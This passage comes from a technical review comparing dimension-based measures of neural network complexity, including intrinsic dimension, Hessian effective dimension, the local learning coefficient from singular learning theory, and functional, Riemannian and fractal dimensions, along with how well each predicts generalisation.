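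The measured dimension therefore separates styles that can reach the threshold mostly by generalising from those that also require memorisation. In the table, every style with a GSM8K test accuracy of 50.1% or less needs at least 533 million parameters, while all but one of the others need fewer than 4 million. Among the eight styles with the highest overall accuracy, the rank correlation falls to about 0.66, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance with so few styles. The 14 styles have only nine distinct dimension values between them, because the sweep tests a limited number of sizes.

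Prasad and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower training thresholds and with a threshold based on validation accuracy. The correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 for the 4B model and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the 1B model. These results do not remove the concern about memorisation, because even the lowest training threshold for the 4B model, 49%, is above the test accuracy of five of the six weakest styles.

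The result is still a genuine prediction, and it fits the argument about chance, because an update that has to memorise answers needs capacity to store them. But a simpler measure, training accuracy after one pass through the data, might predict test accuracy equally well. The model has had little opportunity to memorise by then, so its training accuracy should already be a good guide. Prasad and colleagues had to measure training accuracy to set their threshold, but they did not include it in their comparison.

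They report test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and they tested two models from one family. They also leave open whether other ways of restricting training would rank the styles in the same order. They acknowledge that the measure takes a lot of computation. Someone who only wants to choose a style could instead train once on each set and check accuracy on held-out problems.

### Comparing different networks

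The values for the two Gemma models are not directly comparable because the larger model has to meet a much higher threshold. With executed programs, the 1B model needs 1.03 million parameters and the 4B model needs 1.49 million, although the 4B model is about four times as accurate.

A common threshold causes a different problem when it applies to validation accuracy. Suppose that a network trained in $d$ random dimensions reaches a validation accuracy of

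$$A \cdot \frac{d}{d + 1000},$$

where $A$ is its accuracy after ordinary training. Take two networks with $A = 60\%$ and $A = 90\%$. To reach 50%, they need 5,000 and 1,250 dimensions. To reach 90% of their own final accuracy, both need 9,000. The two networks respond to the restriction in the same way, but the common threshold gives the more accurate one a dimension four times lower.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, this choice reversed the order of LeNet and the residual network. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) require that a complexity measure be computed without a validation set, which rules out both versions. A threshold on training accuracy or training loss would meet this requirement.

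Network size is another difficulty for the measure. Li and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of fully connected networks on MNIST hardly changed with size when the target accuracy was fixed. When the target was set relative to each network's own accuracy, the dimension was somewhat higher for the larger, more accurate networks, the opposite of the proposed relationship. Jiang and colleagues found that deeper convolutional networks almost always had smaller generalisation gaps, and wider ones had slightly smaller gaps on average. If intrinsic dimension stays constant as networks grow, it cannot explain these differences. The two studies used different kinds of network, so this comparison is indirect.

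*Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* gives mixed evidence. For formation energy and the band gap, ALIGNN had the lowest error and needed the fewest dimensions, even though its relative threshold was the strictest. For bulk modulus, the three architectures needed about the same number of dimensions, but the largest error was 36% above the smallest. For the frequencies of atomic vibrations, ALIGNN was the most accurate, but DimeNet++ approached its own best performance with fewer dimensions. The vibration results varied widely between runs.

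With more band-gap data, the dimension rose and the error fell. This does not contradict the theory, because the guarantee depends on $d/n$, the ratio of the dimension to the training set size. For DimeNet++, going from a tenth of the data to all of it raised the dimension at least eightfold, so $d/n$ fell by at most a fifth. Comparisons between training sets of different sizes should use this ratio.

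### Restricting the dimension directly

Researchers can also set the number of trainable dimensions, $d$, and measure how the gap between training and test performance changes. Li and colleagues did this with a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The gap was small when $d$ was low, and the network overfitted when $d$ was high. At a well-chosen $d$, subspace training gave a lower test loss than ordinary training, provided that they used little or no other regularisation.

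In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied the LoRA rank while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images with text, to classify images. The generalisation gap tended to grow with the rank, but more slowly than their theoretical upper bound, which is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{r/n}$ for rank $r$ and $n$ examples. This is unsurprising, because the bound covers the worst possible data and training algorithm.

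Restricting the rank can also limit memorisation. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) argues that LoRA cannot fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples far exceeds the number of independent values in the update, though it treats this limit as a qualitative guide for classification. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text that included medical records. At rank 4, the model memorised almost none of them. At rank 1,024, it memorised nearly half of the records that appeared repeatedly, and at least one other rank tested gave higher accuracy. The learning rate also changed with the rank, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension.

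These experiments vary the number of dimensions available to training, whereas the intrinsic dimension is the number that a task requires. When training is restricted to few dimensions, the gap between training and test performance may be small only because the network fits the training data poorly. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regularising a quantity from using it to explain generalisation. Penalising large weights during training often improves test performance, but the size of the weights is not always a reliable measure of complexity, because rescaling can change it without changing the network's predictions. Similarly, subspace training can reduce overfitting even if differences in intrinsic dimension do not explain why some ordinarily trained networks generalise better than others.

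### What a convincing test needs

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and calculated about 40 complexity measures to find which were useful and which only correlated with generalisation by accident. Their main experiment used all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and batch size. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise it could predict much of the generalisation gap on its own.

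They then checked how often a measure and the gap ranked two networks in the same order. The score is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they are unrelated. They computed this score across all the networks, and also averaged it over comparisons between networks that differed in only one setting. The average matters because a measure can score well across all the networks by tracking a single setting. For example, a hypothetical measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random scores 0.362 across all the networks, higher than many real measures, but only 0.11 on the average. Aghajanyan and colleagues' correlation could have a similar weakness, because their measure might track pretraining and little else.

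A second check is whether the measure still gives information about the gap when one or two of the settings are already known. Jiang and colleagues also warn against testing measures on training sets with varying shares of random labels, because these artificial cases can be misleading. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' shuffled labels and to the training sets in which half the solutions are wrong.

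Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should predict the effect of every change within its scope, not just do well on average. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, they found at least one change to the training set-up for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had difficulty with changes in network width and depth.

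Neither of these comparisons includes intrinsic dimension, nor do the 16 pairs of measures that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested. Intrinsic dimension also could not predict differences in generalisation that come from batch size, learning rate or choice of optimiser, because these settings don't change the loss landscape. Networks that differ only in these settings have solution sets with the same codimension, even if one generalises better. Measuring the dimension separately for each optimiser would give different values, but a poor optimiser would then make the task appear more complex.

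A fair test would therefore mainly vary the architecture and the data. It would train all the networks to the same loss, use one training-loss threshold for the subspace runs, and check each change separately. It should also include simple alternative predictors, such as training accuracy after one pass through the data. With three widths, three depths, ten subspace sizes and three repetitions, the test would take 270 subspace runs, which is feasible for small image classifiers.

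## How does it compare with other dimensions proposed for the same purpose?

Other dimensions proposed as measures of a network's complexity describe the loss or the functions around one trained network, its activations, or the path that training takes. Unlike the codimension of a solution set, most of them can differ between two networks that share an architecture and solve the same task.

### Counting steep directions

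In 1992, David MacKay proposed counting the directions in parameter space that the data determine. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian at a trained network, the effective dimension is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $z$ counts as almost 1, and one far below $z$ counts as almost 0.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution for the parameters and narrows it as data arrive. In linear regression with noise of variance 1 and a prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the data reduce the variance along axis $i$ from $\alpha^2$ to $1/(\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2})$, removing a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2})$ of it. The effective dimension with $z = \alpha^{-2}$ is the sum of these fractions.

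Larsen and colleagues' quadratic estimate of the threshold training dimension has the same form as the effective dimension, with $z = 2\epsilon/R^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss and $R$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. In the valley described earlier, with 100 steep axes and 9,900 flat ones, $z$ values of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 give effective dimensions of 92, 198 and 5,050, so an effective dimension means little unless its $z$ is also given. The quadratic estimate also depends on a starting point, whereas the effective dimension describes only the trained network.

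Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the effective dimension to modern networks. They first trained a network of 2,181 parameters to separate two classes of points in a plane. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions left every point's label unchanged. Moving them only 0.1 along the three steepest directions shifted the boundary between the classes substantially. Networks that differ only along the flat directions therefore seem to compute the same function with different weights.

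They then compared the effective dimension with other measures on CIFAR-100, using only networks with a training loss below 0.1. The table shows each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Measure | ResNet18s of different widths | Convolutional networks of different widths and depths |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Flatness under random changes to the weights | −0.86 | −0.89 |
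| Path norm | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of the path norm | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The effective dimension also followed the double descent of the test loss as the ResNets became wider. It decreased in the widest networks, although they had the most parameters. This is an advantage over the parameter count and over Li and colleagues' intrinsic dimension, which stayed about constant or rose with network size.

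However, the logarithm of the path norm does about as well, and Zhang and Louis found that the path norm can change by several orders of magnitude when only the learning rate changes. A correlation of 0.94 across widths therefore does not show that a measure explains generalisation. The calculation for the ResNets also used only 100 eigenvalues, each of which counts as at most 1, so the calculated effective dimension could not have exceeded 100.

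Like other measures of flatness, the effective dimension changes when the weights are rescaled, as Wilson acknowledges. The earlier network $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$, trained to output 1 for the input 1 with a loss of $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, is an example. It computes the same function at $a = b = 1$ as at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. At a solution, the only nonzero eigenvalue is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second, so with $z = 1$ the effective dimension rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

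### How fast the set of near-solutions shrinks

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, replaces curvature with volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. Take a small ball around a minimum of the expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole source of examples. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings in the ball whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

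$$V(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{\Lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. (The coefficient is usually written $\lambda$, but here $\lambda$ stands for eigenvalues.) If $m = 1$, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\Lambda}$, so specifying a near-solution takes $\Lambda$ more bits.

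For an ordinary smooth solution set of codimension $c$, the loss rises quadratically in $c$ directions and is constant in the rest. The near-solutions extend a distance proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ in each of the $c$ directions, so their volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{c/2}$. The learning coefficient is therefore $c/2$. In the toy problem with ten conditions, the learning coefficient is 5, and doubling it gives the intrinsic dimension, 10.

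For a single parameter $w$ with loss $w^4$, the near-solutions form the interval $|w| \le \epsilon^{1/4}$, which has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the learning coefficient is $1/4$. The loss $w^2$ has a learning coefficient of $1/2$, even though both losses have the same single exact solution, $w = 0$, with codimension 1.

For the loss $x^2y^2$, the exact solutions form a cross made of the two axes. A network with two weights and output $xy$ has this loss if it has to learn to output zero, because setting either weight to zero is enough. Within the square where $x$ and $y$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, the near-solutions satisfy $|xy| \le \sqrt\epsilon$ and have an area of

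$$4\sqrt\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right).$$

The learning coefficient is $1/2$, as for a single line, but the logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the area around the cross is about 0.032, compared with 0.004 around the line where the loss $x^2$ is zero. Two separate lines would account for only 0.008 of the cross's area. The rest comes from the centre of the cross, where the loss is exceptionally flat.

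Codimension does not reflect these differences because it depends only on which settings are exact solutions, not on how quickly the loss rises around them. With 100 parameters, the losses $\sum w_i^2$ and $\sum w_i^4$ both have a solution set of codimension 100, but halving a small tolerance takes 50 more bits for the first loss and only 25 for the second. Training in random subspaces can capture part of this difference because it allows some loss. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a single parameter can be as large as 0.1 under the loss $w^4$ but only 0.01 under $w^2$, so the solution set for $w^4$ is easier to hit.

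Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank of the Hessian, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is at most $2\Lambda$ at any local minimum of the expected loss. The effective dimension is in turn at most the rank. For a smooth solution set, $2\Lambda$ is at most the codimension, because a smooth loss rises no faster than quadratically near its minimum. This gives

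$$N_{\text{eff}}(z) \;\le\; \text{rank of the Hessian} \;\le\; 2\Lambda \;\le\; \text{codimension}.$$

For $w^4$, the last three values are 0, $1/2$ and 1. The Hessian is zero at the minimum, so a curvature-based measure counts $w$ as completely free, while codimension counts it as completely constrained.

### What the learning coefficient says about test error

The learning coefficient has an exact connection to generalisation, but for a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings instead of choosing one network. Settings that fit the data better get more weight. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), this learner's expected generalisation error is $\Lambda/n$, plus terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. Here $\Lambda$ is the coefficient for the whole parameter space, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the predictions.

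For example, if $2\Lambda$ were 750, the error with 50,000 examples would be about 0.0075 nats. This is far below the complexity term of 0.14 for 750 four-bit coordinates, but the two are not equivalent. The 0.14 is part of a guarantee on the error rate that holds for any number of examples, whereas $\Lambda/n$ is an approximation for large datasets and does not apply directly to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

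Muta and Imaizumi take a step towards other training methods. They limit the number of functions needed to approximate every network near a best possible one. Within a distance $\tau$, measured by the loss, this number is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{C}{\tau - \rho}\right)^{2\Lambda}$$

for all $\tau$ above some constant $\rho$. In a covering argument, $2\Lambda$ then takes the place of the number of coordinates $d$, and the parameter count does not appear explicitly. The result applies only if training ends close to a best possible network. It also requires that the network can represent the best possible predictor and that the loss is analytic, which excludes the corners of ReLU units.

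Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of the parameters leave the learning coefficient unchanged. Rescaling the weights stretches the set of near-solutions by a constant factor, which changes $C$ but not the exponent.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

The true learning coefficient is unknown for most networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each type of model usually needs its own mathematical analysis, and that exact results exist for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) deals with models with only two parameters.

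Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficient by disturbing a trained network $w^*$. They let the weights wander at random while the gradient of the loss and a spring-like force of strength $\gamma$ pull them back. The estimate is

$$\hat\Lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss while wandering} - \text{loss at } w^*\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

If the loss barely rises, there are many near-solutions around the network and the estimate is low.

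In a quadratic valley, the average can be calculated exactly, and the estimate is half the effective dimension with $z = \gamma/(n\beta)$. The estimate therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$. In the valley with 10,000 axes, the true coefficient is 5,000, because the loss curves upwards along every axis. With 50,000 examples, the estimate is about 99 when $\gamma = 46$ and about 2,525 when $\gamma = 0.46$. Rescaling the weights can also change the estimate, but not the true coefficient.

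Despite this, when Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. Intrinsic dimension cannot distinguish these networks. The experiment does not show whether the estimates predict accuracy once the training settings are known, because changing the learning rate could affect the estimate and the accuracy separately.

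*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself instead of the exponent. The volume gives the total number of bits needed at one tolerance, while the exponent measures how many more are needed at a stricter one. Two valleys with the same number of curved directions have the same exponent, but the steeper one has a smaller volume. The method needs fewer samples, and it can measure changes in a network's predictions instead of its loss, so the network does not have to be at a minimum.

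### Learning coefficients and compression

A network with many near-solutions around it should tolerate coarser rounding. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make this precise. They prove that, for a model class that contains the true distribution, there is a code that describes a model and $n$ data points with only about $\Lambda \ln n$ nats more than a code that uses the true distribution. A less formal argument suggests that rounding the weights with a loss increase of at most $\epsilon$ takes about

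$$\frac{\Lambda}{D}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits per parameter.

They tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. For each saved version, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose with the estimated learning coefficient, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation. The fits leave out some versions of each model.

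The result supports the idea that the estimates measure a real property of these models, but as with Aghajanyan and colleagues' correlation, both quantities may simply change as training progresses. The theory holds in the limit of small $\epsilon$, and a loss increase of 0.5 is far from that limit, although other tolerances gave similar results.

The Pythia models' learning coefficients rose as the models learned more, whereas in Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiment, the number of dimensions needed to fine-tune RoBERTa-Base fell during pretraining. These results are compatible because the learning coefficient describes the whole model, while the fine-tuning dimension describes only a change to it. They fit the suggestion that pretraining moves complexity from the update into the model, but they come from different models, and Urdshals and colleagues call the relation between the two quantities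 unclear. Because the learning coefficient can rise as a model learns, a lower value indicates a better network only when the networks being compared fit the data about equally well.

### Counting the functions near a network

The functional dimension of a ReLU network is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter its function. To calculate it, we choose a finite set of inputs, work out how each of the network's outputs on them responds to each parameter, and take the rank of the resulting table. The functional dimension is the highest rank over all such sets of inputs.

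*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) works through a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. It has seven parameters. At one setting it computes

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, 2x - 5) + \max(0, 4 - x) + 1\big),$$

which consists of three straight pieces with slopes $-1$, 1 and 2. The middle slope is always the sum of the outer two, so small parameter changes can alter only two slopes, two corners and the overall height. The functional dimension is 5, the highest possible for this architecture. The other two dimensions are redundant because rescaling the weights into and out of either hidden unit can leave the function unchanged.

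The functional dimension can be lower at other parameter settings. For example, it falls to 4 if the output weight of the first hidden unit is zero, because small changes to the two parameters inside that unit then have no effect.

Functional dimension does not depend on how we scale the weights, but it also does not depend on the labels, so a given network has the same functional dimension whether it learned a rule or memorised random answers. A small value alone does not guarantee good generalisation, since functional dimension is at most 1 for the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have infinite capacity.

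### Riemannian dimension

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) proposes a dimension based on a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A layer's weights act on the activations that enter it, so if these activations vary in only a few directions, changes to the weights that act on other directions don't affect the training outputs.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and its input activations lie in 15 directions. Only $15 \times 1{,}000 = 15{,}000$ numbers then affect the outputs, instead of a million. The directions themselves depend on the data, so a valid bound must also pay for describing them, which takes about another 15,000 numbers. In general, the Riemannian dimension is roughly

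$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} (d_l + d_{l-1})\, d_{\text{eff}, l},$$

where $d_{l-1}$ and $d_l$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer $l$, and $d_{\text{eff},l}$ counts the directions in which its input activations vary noticeably. Each direction has a logarithmic weight that depends on the amount of variation, the size of the network's weights and the sensitivity of later layers. These factors mean that rescaling the weights can change the result.

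This approach applies to fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way, so it avoids a main limitation of intrinsic dimension. With high probability, the generalisation gap of every such network whose weights are within a size limit is at most of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, where $d_R$ is the Riemannian dimension. The unconditional version of the theorem requires activations over the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. The version that uses only training examples assumes that activations on new data stay close to the directions seen in training. Li and Xu leave open when this assumption holds.

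They calculated the dimension for fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.1% |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 2.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 7.0% |
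| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 6.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8% |

The dimension mostly falls as networks grow, and for the residual networks the gap falls too. On MNIST, however, the dimension fell by a quarter between the narrowest and widest networks while the gap stayed the same.

The values are also too large for a useful guarantee. For 12 of the 13 networks tested, the Riemannian dimension is higher than the number of parameters. The term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is about 28 for the widest MNIST network and 7 for ResNet-110, while a difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1. The bounds are therefore vacuous unless the unspecified constant multiplying this term is very small. They are loose partly because the calculation treats residual networks as fully connected and uses a crude upper limit on how sensitive the later layers are.

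The results also depend on the cut-off below which variation is ignored. In ResNet-110, the calculation gives the input images zero effective directions, even though the images vary. Li and Xu choose the cut-off separately for each network to minimise the bound, so a coarser cut-off may explain some of the fall in dimension.

### The fractal dimension of a training path

Another group of measures describes the path that the parameters follow during training. A smooth curve has dimension 1, but a sufficiently jagged one can have a higher fractal dimension. To find the box-counting dimension, we cover the path with boxes of side $\delta$ and see how fast the number of boxes needed grows as $\delta$ shrinks. If halving $\delta$ multiplies the number by about $2^s$, the dimension is $s$.

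*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) traces how fractal dimension came to be used for this purpose. Şimşekli and colleagues (2020) modelled stochastic gradient descent as a random process with occasional large jumps, and derived bounds on the largest generalisation gap along its path that are smaller when the path has lower dimension. Birdal and colleagues (2021) removed some of the assumptions and estimated the dimension with persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points at many scales.

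For this purpose, persistent homology amounts to connecting points on the path with the shortest network of lines. If the total length grows like $k^{m}$ for $k$ points, the dimension is $1/(1-m)$. Along a line segment, adding points leaves the total length almost unchanged, so $m = 0$ and the dimension is 1. In a filled square, the spacing between neighbours shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, so the total length grows like $\sqrt k$, which means $m = 1/2$ and the dimension is 2. Dupuis and colleagues (2023) used the same method but measured the distance between two networks by how much their losses differ on the training examples.

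Andreeva and colleagues (2023) proposed using magnitude, the effective number of distinct points at a given scale, instead. For example, two points at distance $a$ have a magnitude of $2/(1 + e^{-ta})$ at scale $t$, which is close to 1 when the scale is too coarse to distinguish them and close to 2 when it is fine enough. The rate at which the magnitude of a whole path grows with $t$ gives another estimate of the path's dimension.

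Tan and colleagues tested the persistent-homology measures. They trained networks to convergence with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size, then recorded another 5,000 steps and calculated the dimension of the path over those steps. The table shows rank correlations with the generalisation gap.

| Network and data | Dimension, distance between weights | Dimension, distance between losses | Learning rate divided by batch size |
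|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

On both image tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the generalisation gap better than either dimension. Learning rate directly affects how far the weights move at each step, so it could produce a correlation between dimension and gap without one causing the other. When Tan and colleagues controlled for learning rate at fixed batch sizes, no significant relationship remained in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but one did remain in most tests on house prices.

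They also deliberately made networks generalise badly by training them on random labels before the real ones. In two of the three image set-ups, these networks had a larger generalisation gap but a lower fractal dimension. Codimension could not identify them either, since they have the same solution set as normally trained networks. In another experiment, with convolutional networks of different widths, neither fractal dimension followed the generalisation gap.

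These failures do not contradict the theorems, because the bounds also contain a term for the mutual information between the training data and the path, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may sometimes dominate. Li and Xu object that fractal dimensions describe behaviour at infinitely small scales, whereas generalisation depends on differences large enough to affect the loss. A recorded path is also a finite set of points, whose exact fractal dimension is zero, so the estimates describe an idealised path that continues forever.

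### The measures side by side

"Reparameterisation" in the table means a smooth, invertible change such as rescaling the weights of a ReLU network.

| Quantity | What it describes | Does reparameterisation change it? | Is there a bound on test error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Solution set | Codimension: no. Measured value: yes | Yes, for training in a random subspace with limited precision |
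| Effective dimension | Curvature at one solution | Yes | For linear models |
| Learning coefficient | Volume of near-solutions around a minimum | True value: no. Estimate: yes | Large-sample formula for Bayesian learning; local covering bound |
| Functional dimension | Functions near one network | No | Not from this number alone |
| Riemannian dimension | Activations and weights of one network | Yes | Yes, but vacuous in the reported experiments |
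| Fractal dimension | Training path | Not for a fixed path, but training may follow another path | Yes, with an extra information term |
| Dimension of activations | Outputs of one layer across a dataset | No | Not from this number alone |

### The dimension of data and activations

Some findings about "intrinsic dimension" concern the data or a network's activations. Li and Xu cite Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who found that the dimension of the activations in convolutional networks first rises across the layers and then falls sharply. Networks with a lower dimension in their late layers tended to generalise better. Li and Xu's results on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. The number of effective directions, summed over all layers, fell from 23,432 in ResNet-20 to 6,925 in ResNet-110, while test error fell from 7.7% to 5.8%.

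These claims concern how a trained network represents its inputs, not how many constraints its parameters must satisfy. The dimension of the data and the number of constraints can differ even in a single linear layer. A layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights. If its input data span a five-dimensional subspace, requiring exact outputs for all the data imposes five constraints on the weights of each output, or 50 in total. The solution set therefore has codimension 50 and dimension 950, while the data have dimension 5.

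Low-dimensional data can reduce the number of constraints, but the dimension of the data alone does not determine that number. Li and colleagues measured a much higher intrinsic dimension on MNIST after shuffling the labels, which does not change the dimension of the images.
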